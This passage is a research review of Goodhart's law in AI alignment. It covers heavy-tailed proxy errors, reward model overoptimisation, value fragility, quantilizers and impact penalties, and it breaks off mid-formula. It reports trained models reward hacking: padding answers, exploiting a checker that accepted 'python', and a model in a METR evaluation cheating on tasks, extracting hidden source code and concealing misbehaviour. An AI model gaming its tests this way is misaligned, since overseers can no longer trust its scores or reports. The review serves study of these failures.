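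*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the options at least four standard deviations above the average are at least five above it. An option with a very high score therefore most likely has both a fairly high value and a fairly high error.

Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose that one plan in ten has a true value of at least 1, one in a hundred at least 2, and each further unit is ten times rarer. A plan's score equals its true value for 999 plans in 1,000, but the chance that a score is too high by at least x is 1/(1,000x²), for any whole number x from 1 upwards.

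| Lowest score accepted | Average true value |
|---|---|
| no selection | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

Choosing plans by their score works well up to a score of about 3, but beyond that nearly all the gain disappears. About one plan in 100,000 has an error of at least 10, while only one in 10 billion has a true value of at least 10, so almost every plan that scores 10 or more has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

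*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If the error is independent of true value, heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than true value, then selecting ever harder returns average true value to its level without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value rises without limit.

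*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that when error and value are independent, selection never makes the expected result worse than a random choice, even in the case it calls "catastrophic". How bad that case is depends on the options. If they are things that people ordinarily do, the result is about as good as ordinary life. Carlsmith's version of the argument considers a random point among all the arrangements of matter an agent could reach, and most of those have nobody alive in them.

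### Heavy tails and language models

Kwa and colleagues focus on a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score replies. They then train the language model to get high scores, while penalising its KL divergence from the base policy, which is its behaviour before this training. They hope that a model that stays close to its old behaviour can't exploit the reward model's mistakes much.

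Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails when the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the base policy's replies are overrated by at least t points with probability 1/t³. Then one reply in a billion is overrated by 1,000 points or more. A policy that produces such replies once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises its average score by at least about 1 point while diverging from the base policy by about 0.02 bits. If it instead produces replies overrated by at least a million points once in a million times, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00004 bits. By using even larger and rarer overestimates, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no divergence and no real improvement.

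To see whether real reward models behave like this, they tested two open models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words), and also gave Starling 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify.

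Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the study also used a search method to find strings that Starling would score highly. Llama was extremely unlikely to produce the best string. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 19 bits, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Another policy with the same divergence could produce only replies that score in about the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's replies.

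This is good evidence that heavy tails weren't a serious problem for these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. A search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and larger models or different tasks might have heavier tails. Financial returns, for example, are known to be heavy-tailed, so a trading agent rewarded for profit would be a different case. Kwa and colleagues also note that a light-tailed score is evidence of a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

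One suggested remedy is to cap the reward or otherwise make its tails light. But this has drawbacks. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid a loss that was already beyond the cap.

### When the worst options are the hardest to judge

Light-tailed errors guarantee a good result only if they are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails for real reward models. Other experiments have found that true performance falls as training raises the score, which independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause. Heavy-tailed errors could cause it, but they think a link between error and true value explains the fall better.

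*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that evaluation errors are likely to depend on a plan's true value, because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is a disaster with a true value of −10, and the rest have a value of 0 or 1. Evaluators judge the ordinary plans perfectly, but overrate half of the disasters by 20 points and underrate the other half by 20. Their errors average zero for every kind of plan, yet all the plans with the highest score, 10, are disasters.

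El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the expected true value of the selected option can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. In their example, the error has an average of zero and the same variance for options of every value, but very large errors are more common among the worst options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. The designers' measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the measure and the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The highest true satisfaction score was 56,539, but the version that did best on the measure had a true satisfaction score of only 986. They don't regard such a simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems, but it does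 show that a high correlation across all the options doesn't guarantee that the option scoring highest on the measure is a good one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possibilities by what happens as selection becomes stricter.

| Case | Correlation among the top scorers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
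| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not specified | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not specified | falls to its minimum |

Independent normal errors belong to the benign case. The top scorers have nearly the same score, so the small differences between them are a poor guide to which has the highest true value, though all are very good. The example with heavy-tailed scores is weak in this sense, and the example in which the expected value falls without limit is strong.

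Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow normal errors to depend on true value. If a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average true value of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the proxy and true value, so a proxy that is positively correlated with true value stays useful however hard anyone selects on it. This is reassuring only if the joint distribution is normal. In a joint normal distribution, the proxy and true value have the same straight-line relationship everywhere, so the model excludes extremal Goodhart and can't describe the farmer's rule, which is right in ordinary cases and wrong in extreme ones.

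With other kinds of dependence, lighter tails can even reduce the expected true value. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are more common where true value is low. The expected true value above a high threshold m is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b (no longer the variance) means a lighter tail. If η is 1 and m is 10, this is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.0001 when b is 5.

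Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. They add that nobody can know in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm, and conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle, for example by stopping training early.

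The second point is stronger than the first. In the example with heavy-tailed scores, the best threshold is around 3, but finding it requires knowing how often the score is wrong by several points, and 999 plans in 1,000 show no error. The claim about the default is harder to support, because having many dimensions doesn't by itself make an error heavy-tailed. The sum of many small independent errors is usually close to normal. Evidence that the options people misjudge most are usually bad would be a better reason to expect the strong case. That pattern seems likely when an agent is looking for ways to impress its evaluators, but it doesn't follow from the proxy being incomplete.

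### Is every small error fatal?

Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists what she sees as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Carlsmith credits her with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being "slightly different". Each removes an entire value, such as boredom or contact with reality, and leaves the rest untouched.

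In the world of happiness and beauty, leaving beauty out lowers true utility by 2.40 units, about 700 times as much as counting happiness 10% too much. If the mistakes in a learned goal are mostly errors of emphasis, its maximum might be nearly as good as the best feasible state. Yudkowsky seems to think that most mistakes are worse than this. Carlsmith quotes his remark that, as an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness mutated, the value of the resulting world would fall off rapidly.

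However, random changes to a description are probably a poor model of how a learning system goes wrong. Changing one letter of a computer program often breaks it completely, whereas a person who learns a concept from many examples usually gets ordinary cases right and makes mistakes in odd ones. This is a reason to doubt that small errors are fatal in familiar states, but a much weaker one for unfamiliar states, where neither the examples nor the 2ε bound offers any protection.

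So Grace's objection refutes the general claim that any error ruins everything, but it doesn't show that the errors in an actual goal would be harmless. To show that, we would need to know whether training tends to leave values out or only to give them the wrong weights, and how the goal ranks states unlike any in the training examples.

### The same argument between people

Carlsmith's main point is that the argument applies to people as well as machines, because people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be happy with experience machines, or with one perfect experience repeated for ever. If they would still feel that way after careful reflection, their ideal future would, by Yudkowsky's standards, be as worthless as one full of paperclips.

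He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because everyone judges moral systems by familiar cases. At the extremes, one system might fill the universe with rats on heroin and another might have everyone sing hymns for ever. Even two utilitarians can disagree at the extremes. One who wants to maximise happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while one who wants only to prevent suffering might prefer it empty.

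Carlsmith describes one possible reply, that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, as a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. People who agree on almost everything might still choose slightly different versions of perfect happiness, each worthless by the standards of the others. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves a year from now, because they will have changed slightly.

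Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. This could be a reason to doubt value fragility, because anyone who agrees with him already believes that many differences in values are not fatal. It can also be read the opposite way, and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x risk from variance in human values* quotes Carlsmith's essay when presenting an argument for taking the risk seriously.

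The first reading seems more natural, but there is little evidence for it. People's trust in one another comes from ordinary life, where laws, other people and limited resources keep anyone from pursuing a goal to its extreme. No one has seen what a kind and sensible person would do with the power to rearrange everything. The comparison is still useful because supporters of value fragility must answer it by saying which differences matter. If two people can safely differ about the value of novelty, a machine could presumably differ from both of them just as much.

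### Values that saturate, and some concern for others

A value saturates if having more of something eventually adds almost nothing. The world that a paperclip maximiser would create fully satisfies an agent that wants at least one paperclip, but the maximiser would be very unhappy with a world that contained only one. Value fragility can therefore hold in one direction between two agents but not in the other.

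If human values saturate, people can get most of what they want from a small part of the world's resources, but they still need that part. An agent whose values saturate has little use for the resources left over, but it also has no particular reason to leave them to people. Carlsmith asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate if saturation turned out to reduce the problem between humans. Perhaps they could, but it would help much more if the agent also cared a little about what others want.

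Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between its own project and other people. If it values resources at 1 per unit when spent on its project and 0.01 per unit when given to people, it gives people nothing, because its project is always the better use. Now suppose its concern for people has diminishing returns, so it values giving them a share s at 0.01 × ln s. Its total utility is then (1 − s) + 0.01 × ln s, which is highest when s is 0.01, so people get 1% of the resources. If the agent controls far more resources than people have today, they could be better off than they are now, even though it cares much more about its project.

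An agent that is unsure what people want faces a similar choice. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that only happiness matters and a 40% chance that only beauty does. If the two compete for a fixed budget at a constant rate, it does best to put everything into happiness, which leaves a 40% chance that the result is worthless. Diminishing returns make it worthwhile to keep some of everything that might be valuable. In Neth's world, where costs rise steeply, the agent chooses 3.58 for happiness and 3 for beauty, and people get at least 70% of the most they could have had, whichever turns out to matter.

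In both examples, the right things have to be among those the agent cares about. An agent that assigns no chance to beauty being valuable will spend nothing on it, and an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what people want could spend their 1% on something they hate. It might not need such a detailed idea if it gave people the resources and let them decide how to use them. But it would then have to care about what people freely choose, because otherwise it could persuade them to spend the resources on its own project.

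## What happens when trained systems are optimised harder?

Researchers can test some of these arguments by training a system on an imperfect score and checking whether the result people want also improves as training continues. Checking this properly is expensive because it requires asking people thousands of times, so most experiments use a stronger AI model as a stand-in for people.

### A synthetic judge

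In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

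They either picked the reply with the highest proxy score out of n (best-of-n sampling) or used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In both cases they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. With the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

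reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Here R is the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had tried at most 1,000 replies, a divergence of about 8.5 bits. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 replies, or about 14.4 bits.

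According to the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 replies, the whole gain would be lost at about 50 billion. That is far more than the paper tested with this method, and it advises caution about extrapolating.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The larger model therefore didn't overshoot sooner here, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

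Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised replies become unlike the ones the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary replies that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't cause the fall.

If that is right, retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimisation should postpone the fall. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the constants stayed the same after each retraining and the distances added up, k rounds of training would make the reinforcement learning curve k times as wide and k times as high. They didn't test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

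The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model may miss the same problems as the proxies, in which case the gold score won't reflect the harm. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the replies instead of a gold model.

### Walking into a wall

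Nobody can compute the exact maximum of a reward model over all possible replies. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) instead used worlds small enough to solve by computer. These were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They increased the optimisation pressure step by step, from nearly random behaviour towards the best policy for each proxy.

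Hard optimisation of a wrong goal left true reward below an earlier peak in only 19.3% of the experiments, which together produced 30,400 data points. That figure counts even tiny falls, and it depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it isn't an estimate for goals people would actually write.

To explain the falls, Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies fill a region with flat walls. Every reward function rises at a steady rate in one direction across this region. Optimising the proxy therefore moves the policy in a straight line until it reaches a wall, then along that wall.

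Suppose that true reward rises by 1 for every metre walked east, and that the proxy rises by 1 for every metre walked in a direction 60° north of east. Someone who follows the proxy for 10 metres gains 5 units of true reward, then reaches a wall that runs 15° west of north. Each metre along the wall raises the proxy by 0.71 but lowers true reward by 0.26, so the 5 units are gone after about 19 metres. A wall that ran due north, or east of north, would not have lowered true reward. The smaller the angle between the two reward directions, the fewer wall directions make true reward fall.

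The walker can't measure true reward, but might know that the true reward's direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the walker can then safely continue until the proxy's gain per metre drops below sin θ times its gain in open space. If θ is 60°, the limit is 0.87, so the walker should stop at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.71. If θ is 30°, the limit is 0.5 and the walker can continue, because any reward within 30° of the proxy still rises along that wall.

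This rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It also requires a reliable value for θ, and anyone who could supply one would already know a lot about the true reward. If the value is too small, true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

### Language models in 2026

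Several groups have recently looked for the same pattern in newer language models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "well organised". Every 20 training steps, they gave the models questions from a separate test and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers as well. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so it would have been too expensive to use throughout training.

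On the medical test, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science test, the gold score fell by more than 21 points between its peak and step 600. The smaller models followed the same course, as their gold scores show:

| Model size (parameters) | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
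|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The stronger judge makes mistakes too. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the judge would only shift the whole curve up or down. Because mistakes that change along with the model could bend the curve, they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the largest model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer on the science test ran to the length limit. This makes it likely that the decline was real, although they ran each version of the experiment only once.

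Training against a more accurate judge can greatly reduce reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either GPT-4o mini or a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed below 30% and showed no upward trend.

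On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. So a better proxy can prevent this decline, at least over the range tested.

However, when Mahmoud and colleagues asked AI judges to compare the answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the model from before training, even when the strong judge had done the scoring. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and longer answers tend to meet more of these. The strong judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric was incomplete, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about features that a goal leaves out.

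In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's experiment to test how much more a proxy can improve replies if it learns from more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

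In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, each doubling of the data supports about one more bit of divergence from the base policy. Optimising beyond that brings no further improvement and risks a decline. They haven't tested this with human preferences or by training the language model itself, so it may not hold for the way developers ordinarily use proxies.

What a proxy learns from each example also seems to affect its robustness. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores with one that also learned from its written comments. The scores-only proxy was much less robust, and over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps every time.

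### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as a system is optimised harder against an imperfect proxy. It can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which true reward can't decline, because the proxy overrates every reply by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged.

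*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers, which mark answers right or wrong during training, and concludes that the kind of error usually matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, yet the model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the marks were correct. Right answers were still rewarded on the other 60% of questions, so on average training pushed the model in the right direction. But another model failed to learn when only 30% of the marks were wrong.

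Errors in a checker are much more dangerous when a model can trigger them on purpose. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

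Chance also affects the outcome. In another study in the survey, ten training runs used the same flawed judge and differed only in their random starting settings. Only five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, although all ten could have exploited the same error. Gupta and Joshi also describe a case in which faulty tests of computer programs raised the training score by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

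For someone who wants to protect the status quo, a fall below the starting point matters more than a fall from the peak. Mahmoud's medical model kept three quarters of its gain on the separate test, so by that measure it was still better than before training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a much worse outcome for a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy score rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, it got 141 of 320 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

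### A model that exploited its tests

The researchers in these experiments usually knew, or could estimate, how far the score had drifted from the truth, but evaluators of new models often don't. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

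The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
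|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It also says that its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared with it showed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

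METR's example shows that a current system can find high-scoring solutions that a test's designers didn't intend, and that it does so often enough to make the score hard to interpret. METR didn't vary the optimisation pressure, so this isn't another measurement of the rise and fall. It also notes that the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats.

### From single answers to the whole world

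Together, the experiments give good support to the claim that proxies tend to become unreliable as a system moves away from the behaviour they were based on. They also show that the distance at which this happens varies greatly. Better judges and more data can extend that distance, while an error that is easy to trigger can ruin the result almost immediately.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about the maximum of a goal over the whole world. In the training experiments, the systems could change little except their own answers, so the worst result was a useless answer. An agent that could rearrange factories or forests would have far more states to choose from, and its mistakes would affect more than its answers.

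The amount of optimisation is also small compared with what reaching a maximum would take. Choosing the best of 60,000 replies takes about 16 bits of optimisation, whereas finding the best state in the earlier ten-feature world takes about 66, and the real world has vastly more features. Researchers have computed exact maxima only in tiny worlds such as Karwowski's grids, where most wrong goals caused no fall. In richer settings such as language, they have seen larger falls but can't find the proxy's maximum, so they don't know what it looks like.

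The pattern could get worse or better with more capable systems. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may stop holding once a model can deliberately manipulate its proxy, which their models were too weak to do. On the other hand, larger reward models and stronger judges were harder to exploit. Running the same experiments with bigger models would help settle this for answers to questions, since a stronger model can stand in for human judgement of a medical answer, for example. It wouldn't settle it for the future of the world, because nobody has a gold model that can score whole futures.

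## Can optimisation be kept close to the present?

Since proxies tend to fail far from ordinary behaviour, an obvious precaution is to let an optimiser improve on the present without letting it go far. Marklund's theorem guarantees that a little optimisation can beat doing nothing, but it doesn't specify where to stop. Several methods are meant to set a limit by restricting how unusual the agent's behaviour can be, how much the agent changes the world, or how high a score it aims for.

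### Choosing at random from the best 1%

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks a base policy's actions by proxy utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser takes the best action. The base policy might be whatever a person would do in the same position. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

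Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a. The quantilizer starts with the highest-scoring action and works down the ranking until the probabilities add up to q. It then chooses among these actions in proportion to D(a) and ignores the rest. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If the base policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. The probability reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. If such actions are equally common at every rank, the probability stays at one in a million.

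The post *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that the most important part of Taylor's work is a theorem that no method offers a better guarantee than quantilizing when all you know about the hidden harm is that the base policy keeps it low on average. This is because a method that makes some action 1,000 times as likely as the base policy does might, for all you know, have picked the one action that does all the harm.

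Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of the guarantee that shows how to choose q. Suppose that true utility is the proxy score minus a hidden loss, and that the base policy's average hidden loss is at most k. Then

average true utility ≥ average proxy score − k/q

For example, suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01.

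| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The proxy score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the possible loss rises in proportion to 1/q, so the best guarantee comes from a moderate q. But a designer who doesn't know k can't tell which q that is.

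The guarantee also weakens if the hidden part of true utility can be a gain as well as a loss. Suppose the top 1% of actions each have a hidden loss of 990 and the other 99% each have a hidden gain of 10. These average to zero under the base policy, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 loses 990 every time. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses have no limit, only plain imitation of the base policy has a guarantee.

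Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people doing three simulated tasks. The first was to drive a car to a finishing line, with a proxy that rewarded being far to the right. Agents that maximised this proxy stayed on the right-hand hill. The second was to make a robot hop, with a proxy that rewarded leaning forward, and the maximisers fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The designer didn't want this, but the maximisers did it.

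The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than simple imitation of all the recordings at driving and pinball, and only the strictest quantilizer, with q at 0.01, did much better than imitation at hopping. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. One likely reason for the weak results is a shortage of data, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

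### Where the 1/q limit breaks down

The limit applies to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and the base policy takes each with probability 1%, so it takes all three once in a million times. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 that ranks options separately at each step might take all three every time. One that ranks whole plans would still take all three at most once in 10,000 times, but there are usually far too many plans to rank.

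*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that their harms are independent, and gives an algorithm that finds a suitable policy with a manageable amount of computation. That is encouraging, but the assumption seems to fail when a disaster depends on a combination of steps.

The base policy matters just as much. If people would cause a disaster one time in 100, the limit for q = 0.01 allows a disaster every time. The limit also applies to good results. If a person would think of a cure for a disease one time in a billion, the quantilizer will find it at most one time in 10 million.

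Another worry is that an agent with modest aims might build a maximiser to achieve them, since a maximiser would certainly succeed. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if building a maximiser would be bizarre under its base policy. This reply is fair if the base policy imitates people who hardly ever build powerful maximisers, but weaker if it imitates AI engineers.

How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The simplest approximation, keeping the best of 100 samples, offers much the same protection, provided the samples come from a safe base policy.

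### Penalties on the states an agent visits

Developers of language models usually prefer a KL penalty to a fixed cut-off. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes that this penalty compare the states that the new and base policies visit, not just the actions they choose, and that it use χ² divergence instead of KL divergence.

A policy whose actions barely diverge from a base policy's can still visit very different states. For example, a delivery robot's base policy might take quiet streets 99% of the time at the first junction and a motorway 1% of the time. A new policy always takes the motorway, then makes every other choice exactly as the base policy would. Averaged over the 1,000 decisions in a trip, the actions diverge by less than 0.01 bits per decision. But the robot spends almost the whole trip in places the base policy seldom visits, and the states it visits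 diverge by about 6.6 bits.

The χ² divergence is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is the share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ₀(s, a) is the base policy's share. Squaring makes it very sensitive to things that the base policy almost never does. Kwa's language model that produces a badly overrated, one-in-a-billion reply once in 1,000 times has a tiny KL divergence from the base policy, but its χ² divergence is about 1,000. In the more extreme case, with even rarer replies, the KL divergence is smaller still, but the χ² divergence is about a million. A χ² penalty therefore closes this loophole in the KL penalty.

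Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. They count it as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. Unlike the 2ε bound, this definition allows the proxy to be wildly wrong in places that the base policy rarely visits, and they find that realistic proxies often are.

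A guarantee follows from the correlation. The part of the proxy that has nothing to do with true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), if the proxy's own is 1, and a policy can raise that part by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. So

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 before an improvement in true reward is certain. A rise of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If r is only 0.5, the same rise guarantees less than 0.07.

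Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on a traffic simulator, pandemic control, blood glucose control, and a language model trained on human feedback. In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars were meant to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy was average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter travel times, but the cars could also raise the average speed on a motorway by keeping other cars from joining it.

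In all four cases, optimising the proxy alone left true reward below the base policy's level. Penalising differences from the base policy in visited states raised true reward above that level. It also did better than penalising differences in actions. In some cases, the action penalty was hard to tune to prevent reward hacking while still allowing much improvement. The χ² version was less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the KL version and often achieved a higher true reward.

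This is better evidence than a theorem alone, because the proxies were ones that a designer might choose. However, the designer has to know r to set the penalty correctly, and measuring r requires some knowledge of true reward. The χ² divergence is also infinite for anything that the base policy would never do, so the method can't recommend a new kind of medicine that no one would have tried. Staying close to ordinary behaviour also doesn't always keep the world close to its present state, because one fairly ordinary action, such as pressing the wrong button, can change a great deal.

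### Measuring the impact on the world

Impact measures penalise an agent for changing the world. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it, a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein compares the likely states of the world with those that would be likely if the agent didn't exist, and heavily penalises the agent if they differ much. The difficulty is deciding which differences matter, since even moving an arm disturbs billions of air molecules.

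Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts lost options. It compares the present state with a baseline state and asks how easily the agent could get from each to every other state. The penalty is

(1/N) · Σ max(0, R(baseline → s) − R(now → s))

Here N is the number of states, and R is 1 if the agent can reach s immediately, 0 if it never can, and between 0 and 1 if it takes time. Suppose a room has four possible states, because a vase is whole or broken and a chair is by the door or by the window. If we ignore travel time, a robot that moves the chair can still reach all four states, so its penalty is 0. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so its penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

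Shah's apple-picking task showed that a penalty for losing options gives an agent no information about what people want done.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. These can be random. If Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a, the penalty for a is

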